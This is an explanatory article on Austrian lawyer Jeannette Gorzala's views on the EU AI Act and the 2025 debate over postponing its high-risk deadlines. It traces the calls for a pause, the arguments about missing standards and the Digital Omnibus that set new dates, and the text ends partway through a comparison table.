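# Jeannette Gorzala's opposition to delaying the EU AI Act in 2025

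## Who Jeannette Gorzala is and what the AI Act's timetable required

Jeannette Gorzala is an Austrian lawyer who specialises in business law and artificial intelligence. Before the European Union's AI Act became law, she defended it against the claim that it would hold back European companies. She argued that Europe had fallen behind because it invested too little and lost its researchers. She saw the way authorities put the Act into practice as the next priority.

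The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. In 2025, companies and several governments asked the EU to "stop the clock" by postponing stages that had not yet begun. Gorzala's earlier statements are relevant to that dispute but don't establish her position on it. They are about whether Europe needed a binding law at all, and someone can support the law but think its deadlines are too early.

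### Career and posts

Gorzala founded the law firm go_legal, which advises companies on business law and new technologies. According to UNLEASH's 2024 conference biography, *Jeannette Gorzala*, she has more than 15 years' experience in corporate law, mergers and acquisitions, and digital law, and previously worked for international law firms and investment banks. Her second business, Act.AI.Now, trains organisations in AI literacy, the basic knowledge staff need to use AI systems sensibly. She was its chief executive when she spoke at an Austrian conference in 2024. She has advised Fortune 500 companies and public institutions, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Jeannette Gorzala*. Both businesses serve clients preparing for the AI Act, so she knows the compliance work at first hand and has a commercial interest in companies taking the law seriously.

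Her public role is on the Austrian government's AI advisory board. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023) records that Florian Tursky, then State Secretary for Digitalisation, presented the board on 12 December 2023. The Austrian government's *Umsetzungsplan 2024* (2024), a plan for carrying out the national AI strategy, dates the board's creation to 2024 and gives its purpose as supporting the Act's implementation in Austria. The board is attached to the AI service desk at RTR, the country's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. Slides from RTR list eleven members, with Horst Bischof of Graz University of Technology as chair and Gorzala as his deputy. They advise the federal government, follow the technology's development and help set priorities. The board has no power over the dates in an EU regulation,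 which only the EU's legislators can change.

Digital Austria, the government's digital policy site, lists Gorzala on the board for AI Austria, an independent think tank where she was chief policy officer in 2024. That year she was also vice president of the European AI Forum, an industry association. The forum represented more than 2,000 entrepreneurs, according to WAICF's *Jeannette GORZALA*, a biography for an AI festival in February 2024.

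The forum later supported a delay. The technology news site DIGIT named it among the backers of an open letter calling for a pause, alongside executives from Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and other large companies. Her title at the forum therefore doesn't show what she thought of the pause, and it is uncertain whether she still held the title by then. The biographies that mention the forum date from 2024 or slightly earlier. SwissCognitive's *Jeannette Gorzala*, an undated profile, mentions neither the forum nor AI Austria. It describes her as running go_legal and Act.AI.Now, serving as vice chair of the Austrian board and belonging to working groups of the EU AI Office. The European Commission set up that office in 2024 to oversee general-purpose models, so the profile cannot be older than that and may well be from 2025. On this evidence, the board and the two businesses are the posts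 most likely to have continued into the year of the dispute, though no dated source confirms this.

### Her view of the Act before 2025

Gorzala gave her fullest defence of the Act in *According to all the rules of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the Austrian security and communication systems maker Schrack Seconet, soon after EU negotiators reached political agreement on the text in December 2023. She called the EU a trailblazer, then asked what the guidelines for high-risk uses and generative models would look like and how the future AI authority would enforce them. Asked whether regulation might hinder innovation, she replied that Europe had produced no major generative AI company even without an AI Act, because it had recognised the trend too late, invested too little and lost talent to the United States.

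She also thought parts of the Act would help companies. Start-ups could experiment in "sandboxes" (test environments supervised by a regulator), and research was exempt. Equal rules across the EU would create a single market for AI, which she expected to be a significant relief for developers.

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, when training them takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Gorzala criticized this kind of numerical threshold as easy to circumvent. She was happier with the documentation duties, because providers had disclosed too little for anyone to judge the risks properly.

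On 16 April 2024, Gorzala spoke in the Austrian parliament at a forum on AI in the country's economy. Her keynote was about media and democracy, and much of it covered deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that could pass for real. In the transcript, the Austrian Parliament's *KI-Anwendungen in Österreichs Wirtschaft* (2024), she goes through the labelling rules and finds an exception to almost every one. Artistic works get lighter treatment, for example, and text under editorial control needs no label. She said the exceptions left consumers and the media industry confused, and that clarity was urgently needed.

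In the panel discussion afterwards, Gorzala argued that the EU needed a binding law because not everyone acts on recommendations. Europe had had ethical guidelines for AI since 2018, she said, but they were voluntary, and serious harm, including financial loss, had still occurred. Isabell Claus, co-founder of the Viennese company thinkers.ai, objected that entrepreneurs would stay out of the market if they could not tell how the law would classify their product's risk. Gorzala answered that the Act could not be the obstacle to innovation, since it did not yet exist. She blamed a culture with little tolerance for failure and a lack of investment in infrastructure and young companies.

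That answer is right about the past. Europe's weakness in AI did predate the Act, and Claus herself had described three decades of failure to build internationally successful technology companies. But it addresses Claus's actual complaint less well, because an expected law may deter investors before it applies. Tristan Post, who teaches AI and entrepreneurship at the Technical University of Munich, raised a more practical difficulty on the same panel. He said that much of the Act still had to be worked out in detail and that start-ups did not know how to prepare for it. He feared a repeat of what he had seen with medical devices, where some companies no longer launch products in Europe because the regulation costs too much.

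Post's difficulty resembles the main one in 2025, and Gorzala's call for clearer media rules shows that she saw part of it. Faster guidance or later deadlines can fix unclear rules, but in April 2024 she did not have to choose between them.

### Risk categories and application dates

The Act imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. ITnation's *The EU AI Act unpacked* describes four levels of risk. The highest covers banned practices such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. High-risk systems, the second level, may go on sale but carry heavy duties. The third level includes chatbots that could pass for human and carries lighter duties, mostly to tell people what they are dealing with. The lowest includes the images in a video game, which fall outside the rules.

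An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, so a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on machinery and medical devices, and AI that forms a safety-relevant part of a product covered by those laws can also be high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, however their customers use the model.

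The first two dates below appear in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025), a law firm's briefing of 2 July. The last two appear in a webinar from the legal publisher LexisNexis (2026), which lists the original dates beside the later ones.

| Original application date | Time since entry into force | Duties that start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | 6 months | Prohibited practices; AI literacy |
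| 2 August 2025 | 12 months | General-purpose AI models; penalties, except for providers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | 24 months | High-risk systems under Annex III; transparency duties; regulatory sandboxes |
| 2 August 2027 | 36 months | High-risk systems in products under Annex I |

When Addleshaw Goddard published its briefing, the bans had applied for five months and the rules for general-purpose models were a month away. A company selling hiring software had thirteen months left to comply, and a manufacturer of AI-controlled machinery had twenty-five. The transparency duties Gorzala had discussed in parliament were due to apply on the same day as the rules for hiring software.

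### What harmonised standards are for

Companies needed most of that time for the high-risk duties, which the Act states in general terms. In slides for a Copenhagen summit, Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards (2025), lists what a provider must have in place before selling a high-risk system in the EU, including risk management, good data, automatic record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then has to carry out a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

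A law can require an appropriate level of accuracy without specifying which tests the maker of a hiring program must run or what error rate is tolerable. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them in a joint committee, and the Commission can then publish a reference to each standard in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, as Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes, and a company may prove compliance another way.

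The committee builds on existing international standards where it can, though Danish Standards says these must share the Act's objectives and cover the same type of risk. That condition is demanding because the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a standard that helps an organisation manage risks to itself may do little for a rejected job applicant.

If the standards come late and the date does not change, the maker of the hiring program must still comply by 2 August 2026. It must work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires, without a presumption of conformity to rely on if an authority disagrees. That is a serious risk, because fines under the Act run up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. Under Article 43, providers of certain biometric systems also lose the option of assessing the systems themselves and must bring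 in an outside assessment body if they have no harmonised standard or equivalent specification to follow. Even a standard that arrives shortly before the deadline may be of little use to a company that has already designed and documented its product.

On 10 October 2025, while Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the EU, its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said that companies lacked the right guidelines and standards, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?" (Agence Europe, *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*). The standards are optional, so companies could comply without them, but doing so is more expensive and less certain. This affects small companies most, because they are the least able to pay for a legal opinion on every open question.

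### Pause, grace period and simplification

Politicians and companies discussed several remedies in 2025, often calling them all "delay". The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU adopted in June 2026, contains an example of each. Schoenherr's *European Commission presents "Digital Omnibus" package* (2025) reported that the Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025.

"Stopping the clock" means postponing the date a duty begins to apply without changing the duty itself. CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays* describes the mechanism as a pause in the deadlines until the tools for compliance are ready. In the LexisNexis table, the maker of the hiring program must comply with the same high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

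With a grace period, the duty still starts on time, but some companies are temporarily exempt or breaches carry no fine for a while. Providers of systems that generate text or images must mark the output in a machine-readable way from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus gives those whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026. The original Act also had a grace period (see the table above), since the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 without fines for their providers. Another was under discussion in November 2025. PYMNTS's *EU Slows AI Act Rollout While Industry Calls for Clarity Over Leniency* cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels might put off fines for transparency breaches until 2027.

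Simplification permanently changes the AI literacy duty rather than postponing it. The original Act obliged companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. After the Omnibus, according to the LexisNexis webinar, they need only make an effort, with no particular level to reach. The speakers regarded this as a considerable weakening of a central provision.

The difference matters when judging a proposal. A pause may be reasonable when standards are late, but pointless when a rule is badly drafted, because the rule will be just as bad when the pause ends. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) makes this criticism of the Omnibus, arguing that the EU promised simplification but mostly delayed the rules.

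On 4 July 2025, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause for the AI Act. The August deadline for general-purpose models was four weeks away, and the voluntary code of practice meant to help their providers comply had not yet appeared. But Regnier did not rule out simplification, and IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* noted that policymakers were already considering it for the EU's digital rules as a whole.

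## The calls to postpone the Act and the arguments for them

Regnier was answering a campaign that had begun in May 2025, when press reports suggested that the Commission might postpone parts of the Act. Between then and October, governments, trade associations and companies asked for delays of different lengths to different duties. Most of them pointed out that the standards and guidance companies needed were late.

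### Poland's proposal in June

Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, until the end of June. In April it invited thirteen industry associations to a round table on simplifying the EU's digital laws. It collected the most common suggestions in a note for ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). One suggestion was to postpone a law's application dates, as the EU had just done with its sustainability rules, "if compliance tools like standards are not available". The note listed the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, as candidates. It did not specify how long the delay should be and offered the idea only for further analysis.

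Ministers discussed the postponement mechanism in Luxembourg on 6 June. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, promoted it in the public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Jan Kavalírek, Czechia's deputy industry minister, wanted a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, as Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Spain's minister, Óscar López Águeda, supported simpler rules but not deregulation, and said the task was to synchronise clocks, not stop them. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to reviewing the deadlines because the standards were missing, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). Denmark's Caroline Stage Olsen called for a moratorium on all new digital rules, heise online's *AI Regulation*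 reported.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". She also complained that the discussion had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process.

The rules for general-purpose models were the most urgent case and the hardest to postpone. They would apply from 2 August, only an amending law could move that date, and the Commission did not plan to propose one until the last quarter of the year. As a workaround, Standerski suggested on 11 June that the Commission could informally agree not to take governments to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the rules in the meantime, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (2025).

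### CCIA Europe and the company letter

On 26 June, as heads of government met in Brussels, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta, asked them to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) did not specify how long the delay should last, but was mainly concerned with the rules for general-purpose models, then five weeks away. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had become the first EU leader to call for a formal pause, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*. He said the rules were "confusing" without common standards.

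Start-up founders and investors, including people from the AI video company Synthesia and the fund Cherry Ventures, then asked the EU in a letter to halt its plans until critical parts of the rules were clear. A larger letter followed a few days later (Quinn, *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*) and became public on 3 July (Kroet, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, 2025). It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business campaign led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The heads of ASML and the French AI developer Mistral signed it, and Daniel Abbou signed for the European AI Forum, where Gorzala had been vice president. Quinn counted 49 signatories at the time, and the initiative's website lists 58.

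The signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" covering both the general-purpose and high-risk duties. They wanted to give companies time to prepare and legislators time to simplify the rules further.

### The Commission's refusal

Regnier rejected the calls for delay the next day, saying the EU had "legal deadlines established in a legal text", including the August 2026 date for the high-risk rules, as Foo reported in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He was right about the law, but the Commission can propose an amendment, and that same week Virkkunen said she would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules. Her decision would depend on whether the standards were finished, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

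Companies therefore heard conflicting messages within a few days about whether there might be a pause. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, had offered an explanation in June, when he told Andrews that the Commission was "heavily divided", with camps fighting each other and briefing the press differently.

The general-purpose duties began on 2 August as planned, which disposed of half of the companies' request. The argument moved to the high-risk rules.

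### Draghi, Denmark and Germany in the autumn

In Brussels on 16 September 2025, Mario Draghi called for a pause to only the Act's high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks" (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025). Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, had written an influential report on EU competitiveness in 2024. He said that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications", and that the code of practice, which most major developers had signed, and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities for general-purpose models.

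He set no end date. He doubted the duties themselves and did not mention late standards. His condition is hard to meet, since many of the drawbacks will show only once companies have to comply. He also wanted enforcement to be based on assessing a model's demonstrated risks after the fact. The Act's high-risk regime requires checks before a system goes on sale, so his proposal would mean redesigning it.

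On 22 September, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a European Parliament committee that an "overall moratorium" was not under consideration, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. His wording left room for a partial one. A day later Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency in July, asked the other governments whether the late standards could justify a pause. They were still divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. In October Agence Europe listed Denmark, Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters of a pause.

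Denmark's request grew during 2025. Earlier in the year, the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy* called for postponing the high-risk duties unless the standards were finished in time. By 14 October, the Danish Government (2025) was asking for a delay of "at least a year" without that condition. It also wanted to turn the AI literacy duty into non-binding guidance.

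In October, Germany's digital ministry drafted a paper seeking a one-year delay and lighter duties, as Bertuzzi reported in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* (2025). The federal government later asked for one more year for high-risk systems under both Annex I and Annex III, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. It also proposed deleting the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires some users of high-risk systems to examine how those systems could affect people's rights. France's digital minister said on 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal, that France also backed the one-year delay (Brandstätter (2025), in *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*).

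### The argument from missing standards

The strongest argument for delay is that the standards and guidance are late, and companies cannot comply with duties whose technical content they do not know. On this view, enforcing the duties anyway would waste money and keep useful products off the market, so the application dates should follow the standards.

There is good evidence that preparations for the Act ran late. DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025) reported that key standards due in August 2025 had been delayed until well into 2026. The code of practice missed its deadline of 2 May, and the Commission issued its guidance on banned practices two days after the bans took effect. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also found slow progress on standards, as well as delays in setting up national enforcement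 authorities. The EU's legislators eventually acknowledged the delays, and the Council of the European Union's text of the 2026 amending law cites the late standards in its second recital.

Stage Olsen's claim in October that companies "cannot" comply is more doubtful, because the standards are optional. Her ministry had earlier made a better version of the argument, writing that postponement would give companies "the time to adapt which was foreseen in the AI Act". If the standards had arrived in August 2025, the maker of a hiring program would have had a year to test its product against them before the duties began. It will have only a few weeks if they arrive in the middle of 2026.

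This version of the argument also implies that the delay should last about as long as the standards are late. A year is a reasonable estimate for high-risk systems. Two years is much harder to justify for general-purpose models, whose code of practice was due only three months before the duties began. The argument also does not support postponing duties that companies can meet without any standard, so Czechia's request to postpone everything needed further justification.

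The claim about waste is plausible. A provider that guesses what the law requires may build and document its record-keeping and human oversight, then have to redo the work when the standard appears. A more cautious provider might wait. Stage Olsen also said in July that companies should not spend heavily on unnecessary implementation (Kroet (2025), in *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*). But the advocates of delay offered little evidence of how much money or how many products were at stake. The company letter contains no estimate. CCIA Europe cited €3.4 trillion, but that is the Commission's projection of what AI could add to the EU economy by 2030, not an estimate of what keeping the dates would cost. Some early spending would also remain useful because, as DLA Piper noted, existing international frameworks for managing AI risk recommend similar controls.

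These arguments appeal to legal certainty, the principle that people bound by a law should be able to know in advance what it requires and when it applies. CCIA Europe used the term when it said that developers needed a pause to have legal certainty while standards were unavailable. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said the signatories of the company letter accepted the need for rules and that "their concern is legal certainty".

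They were concerned about what the law requires. In June, Virkkunen complained about uncertainty over when it applies, because a company that expects the date to move has less reason to prepare. Appealing to legal certainty therefore doesn't decide the dispute, since the maker of the hiring program is unsure what to build under a fixed date and unsure when the product must be ready under an open-ended pause.

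### Objections to the law itself

Other arguments for delay concerned Europe's competitiveness. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce on 6 June, Helzer and Torres (2025) backed Poland's proposal. They called the Act's language overly broad and said it risked "doing more harm than good" to European competitiveness. Draghi also cited Europe's weakness in AI when making his request, noting that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year and the EU three.

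If these objections are right, postponing the Act is a poor remedy. A definition that is too broad in 2026 will still be too broad in 2028, and a law that makes European companies uncompetitive will do so whenever it takes effect. It would be better to amend the Act, or to repeal it if the damage outweighs the protection. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) argues along these lines that the EU updates the Act too slowly to keep up with the technology, and that a pause would not change this.

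A delay can still help if amendments are on the way, since companies would otherwise work for a year to comply with a duty that legislators are about to delete. The company letter relied partly on this argument, which may explain why the signatories wanted a two-year delay. They did not say in the letter which duties should go, only that they had "detailed proposals". Germany and Denmark were more open about what they wanted to change, but each asked for later dates and fewer duties in the same paper, though the late standards justify only the later dates. Combining the two requests worried more than 50 civil society and consumer organisations, which warned in July that simplification could become deregulation (Kroet and Genovese, in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*).

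### Poland's condition

Standerski stayed closest to the argument that standards were missing. He told Bertuzzi that governments wanted enforcement to depend on whether the compliance tools were ready, and did not want to freeze it. If the standards and the code arrived on time, the original dates would stand. He warned against a pause without conditions.

Industry helps write the standards, and Bertuzzi noted that companies may slow their work on them if they expect a postponement. Standerski said this led some governments to fear that a conditional date would never arrive, and others to fear that a fixed delay of, say, six months would end with the standards still missing. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, concluded that a delay would be credible only if it required visible progress on standards and national authorities.

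The first fear applies to CCIA Europe's request, because no one could say when "all missing elements" would be in place. The second applies to the two-year delay the companies wanted and the one-year delay Germany wanted. By September some governments were seeking a compromise. At a round table held by the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, governments that wanted to suspend the high-risk duties said that any pause should be "limited and targeted, as opposed to open-ended".

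## Gorzala's case for keeping the timetable

There is no confirmed statement by Gorzala from 2025 or later on postponing or simplifying the AI Act, or on the Digital Omnibus. Her biographies don't mention the pause, and her known remarks on the Act came before the dispute, so the description of her as an opponent of delay is unconfirmed. The Austrian press or AI Austria may have published her view, but without a dated statement it is impossible to say whether she rejected every postponement or only a general pause, which simplifications she accepted, or whether the Omnibus changed her mind.

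Gorzala advised on compliance with the Act, so she had a commercial interest in whether it was delayed, as did the companies that asked for more time.

Other people did argue in public against a pause. Their reasons differ, and none of them can stand in for hers.

### The European AI Forum's position

The European AI Forum, which Gorzala had represented as vice president and which had backed the company letter, repeated its call for a delay in the autumn. In its consultation response of 14 October, *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), the Forum asked the EU to postpone the high-risk duties under both annexes, and the penalties attached to them, by at least 12 to 24 months. It argued, citing studies it did not name, that providers would need 12 months or more to apply the standards once they appeared.

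That estimate supports the lower end of the forum's range better than the upper end. If the standards came out in mid-2026, a company that needed 12 months to comply would finish in mid-2027. A two-year delay makes sense only if the standards slip by another year or the work takes much longer than the forum's minimum. The forum also said that preparing a high-risk system for compliance could cost a start-up tens of thousands of euros, but a pause would postpone most of that cost without reducing it.

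To reduce it, the forum wanted changes to the duties themselves:

- The EU should delete or clarify the AI literacy duty.
- Providers should no longer have to register systems that fall under a high-risk heading but qualify for an exemption.
- A company that successfully completes a regulatory sandbox should gain a presumption of conformity for the system it tested there.
- One assessment should satisfy both the Act's fundamental rights check and the similar one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

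The third request is consistent with Gorzala's praise for the sandboxes in her earlier interview. The first request could have reduced demand for the literacy training that her company, Act.AI.Now, sells. Neither connection shows what she thought of the forum's paper.

The forum also suggested giving companies early access to near-final drafts of the standards, with a warning that the text might change. An opponent of delay could accept this, since it gives companies more time to prepare without moving the deadline.

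### Legal certainty as a reason to keep the dates

Supporters of delay and a start-up lobby both appealed to legal certainty. Marianne Tordeux-Bitker, director of public affairs at France Digitale, which represents start-ups and venture capital investors, said that businesses had been adapting to the Act for over a year. In an article of 28 May 2025 republished by BeBeez, she told the technology news site Sifted that reopening the text "creates total uncertainty" and was contemptuous of businesses.

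Her complaint depends on companies spending money according to the law as it stands. Legislators can move the Act's dates only by amending it, and until they finish, nobody knows the new date or what else will change. Meanwhile, a company must either carry on with work that may prove unnecessary or stop and risk missing the original deadline, a choice it wouldn't face if legislators left the law alone.

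France Digitale doesn't address the objection that a fixed date without standards also creates uncertainty, and the European AI Forum's 12-month estimate gives that objection practical weight. At most, France Digitale's argument shows that a pause would add a second source of uncertainty. A company with no standard to follow might reasonably accept that in exchange for another year.

The argument is stronger against simplification than against a pause. If only the date moves, a company that has already built its record-keeping and human oversight can still use them later. It loses its head start over competitors that waited, which is unfair but limited. If legislators delete the duty to have these systems, some of the money spent on them is wasted. Tordeux-Bitker was objecting to a reopening of the text, which could lead to both delay and deletion.

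Supporters of the delay later faced the problem she had described. In *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025), a press release of 20 November, the European AI Forum's president, Daniel Abbou, welcomed the Commission's proposal because it would give companies time to integrate standards "before sanctions take effect". But the forum warned that Parliament and the Council had only around seven months to agree before the high-risk duties began, and that this short timeline was creating significant uncertainty. Until the two institutions agreed, the maker of the hiring program had to plan for two possible deadlines.

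By then, however, dropping the proposal would not have restored certainty, because some companies would already have slowed their preparations, expecting a later date. Legal certainty was a good reason not to reopen the Act in May 2025, but after November it was mainly a reason to decide quickly.

### Zenner and Hallensleben

Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who has chaired the European committee writing the AI standards, argued in IAPP's *Don't abandon our values* that simplification, clarification and "even some recalibration" of the Act were necessary. They wrote that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative", but that the need for preparation did not justify a long-term suspension of enforcement.

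Zenner and Hallensleben take the late standards seriously, as one would expect given that Hallensleben has led the work on them. The weakness of their position is that "a few more months" is well short of the 12 that the European AI Forum thought companies needed after the standards appeared. If the forum was right, the extension they had in mind would have left many small providers unprepared, and they might have seen a long enough extension as a suspension. Their distinction between the two is still useful because it ties extra time to work that companies and standards bodies have to finish.

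They also argued that a long suspension would hurt the EU's reputation by confirming the criticism that it is good at drafting laws and bad at implementing them. But applying the high-risk rules on time, with standards missing and some national authorities not yet in place, would have supported the same criticism. The late preparations had already done much of the damage. A long suspension could add to it by taking pressure off the people who still had to finish that work.

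The United States had reportedly asked Brussels to stop enforcing the law, and Zenner and Hallensleben also did not want the EU to use its freedom to regulate as a bargaining chip in trade talks. This is a good reason to reject a pause offered as a trade concession. It is a weak argument against Denmark's or Poland's requests, which rested on missing standards rather than American pressure.

### Civil society organisations

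More than 50 civil society and consumer organisations wrote to the Commission in July 2025 to warn against deregulation, but they were less concerned with companies' planning. The Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works publicised a similar appeal, which may be the same letter. According to the group's undated notice, *Open Letter*, the appeal was for Virkkunen and the EU's heads of state and government to keep implementation on track and pass implementing legislation within the year, to protect people's rights.

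The business case for delay mostly leaves out the harm to those rights. During a pause, a provider can sell a hiring program without meeting the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight. Stricter rules a year later would not help an applicant whom the program wrongly rejected in the meantime. Companies can count the money they might waste on early compliance, but nobody keeps a similar count of the harm it would have prevented.

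Job applicants would still have some protection in the meantime. Discrimination law already applies to hiring, and the GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. The European AI Forum cited the overlap between this assessment and the AI Act's when it asked for a single assessment. Legal duties also give little protection if no authority is ready to enforce them. The request for implementing legislation is therefore as important as the request about dates, at least where it covers the national laws that give authorities their powers.

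In parliament in 2024, Gorzala said that voluntary guidelines had failed to prevent serious harm. That is the closest she is known to have come to this concern. Her remark could support an argument against postponement, since a delay would prolong the period without binding rules for high-risk AI systems, but there is no record that she made that argument.

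## How the Digital Omnibus changed the deadlines

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and guidance. Parliament and the Council kept the delay but replaced that condition with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

### The Commission's movable date

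The Council of the European Union circulated a draft under which the high-risk duties would begin only after the Commission formally decided that companies had adequate support for complying with them. Providers of Annex III systems would then have six months, and providers of Annex I systems twelve. The support could include harmonised standards, Commission guidelines, or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission adopts when standards are lacking. The draft did not define "adequate", so the Commission would have had wide discretion over the date.

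If the Commission made no decision, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. To start the rules for hiring software earlier, it would have had to decide before 2 June 2027.

The mechanism resembled the conditional delay that Poland's Dariusz Standerski had sought in June 2025. The latest possible dates addressed some governments' fear that a conditional deadline would never arrive, but they also gave companies a reason to work slowly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, wrote in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), on the day of the proposal, that a company would do its best to delay the standards to get the latest deadline.

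Caroli also thought the debate put too much blame on the standards, which are optional. By her account, the governments debating a delay were partly responsible for the need for one, because they had not finished setting up the national enforcement authorities, without which the Act cannot work.

The Commission did not carry out the usual impact assessment for the proposal because it regarded the changes as technical. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), it estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. This estimate covers every change in the proposal and does not separate out the savings from the later deadlines.

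### Eight months of negotiation

Parliament and the Council had to finish work on the Omnibus before 2 August 2026, when the original high-risk rules were due to start. Caroli warned that if they were late, the old rules might apply for a few months until the Omnibus replaced them. The Commission could have avoided this by proposing the new dates in a separate short law, which she thought could pass in as little as a couple of months, but it put them in a package with more contentious changes. She compared the Omnibus with the EU's earlier package on sustainability rules, where Parliament had needed almost nine months just to adopt its negotiating position.

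The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also objected to the movable date in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They acknowledged the reasons for a postponement but warned that a variable deadline could undermine legal certainty, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also worried about people's rights, since the technology would keep changing before the rules applied. Pingen noted in the law journal eucrim that they asked legislators to consider keeping the existing timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

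By early April both Parliament and the Council had adopted positions with the later dates, and their negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. This was six days before the old deadline, so the gap Caroli had warned about did not occur.

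### What the final law contains

The new dates are fixed, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and the Council adopted, gives the Commission no power to change them. Its preamble calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but companies must comply on the set date even if the standards and guidance are not ready.

The legislators also rejected or softened several of the Commission's other proposals. The Commission had wanted to remove companies' AI literacy duty and have governments and the Commission encourage training instead. The final text keeps a weaker duty on companies, so they still have some legal reason to buy the kind of training Gorzala's business sells.

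The legislators also compromised on registration. The Commission had proposed abolishing it for systems that fall under a high-risk heading but qualify for an exemption, as the European AI Forum had requested. Caroli doubted that this would save companies much, since they had to provide only nine pieces of basic information. The legislators kept the registration requirement but removed two of the nine items from the form.

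The Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format. The legislators shortened this grace period to 2 December 2026.

The Omnibus did not move the date for general-purpose models. Their providers' duties had already begun on 2 August 2025, and under the original *Article 113, EU AI Act*, fines for breaching them could be imposed from 2 August 2026.

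The legislators also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers providers whose systems foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, even if the provider did not intend it. They also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. Machine makers will instead meet equivalent AI requirements under the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must amend in time for August 2028.

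### What a company selling a hiring tool could know

Suppose that in late November 2025 a company is planning to launch a program that ranks job applicants. The three versions of the law treat the program as follows.

| Version | When the duties apply | Which tools stay outside unless redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | Those first sold before 2 August 2026 |
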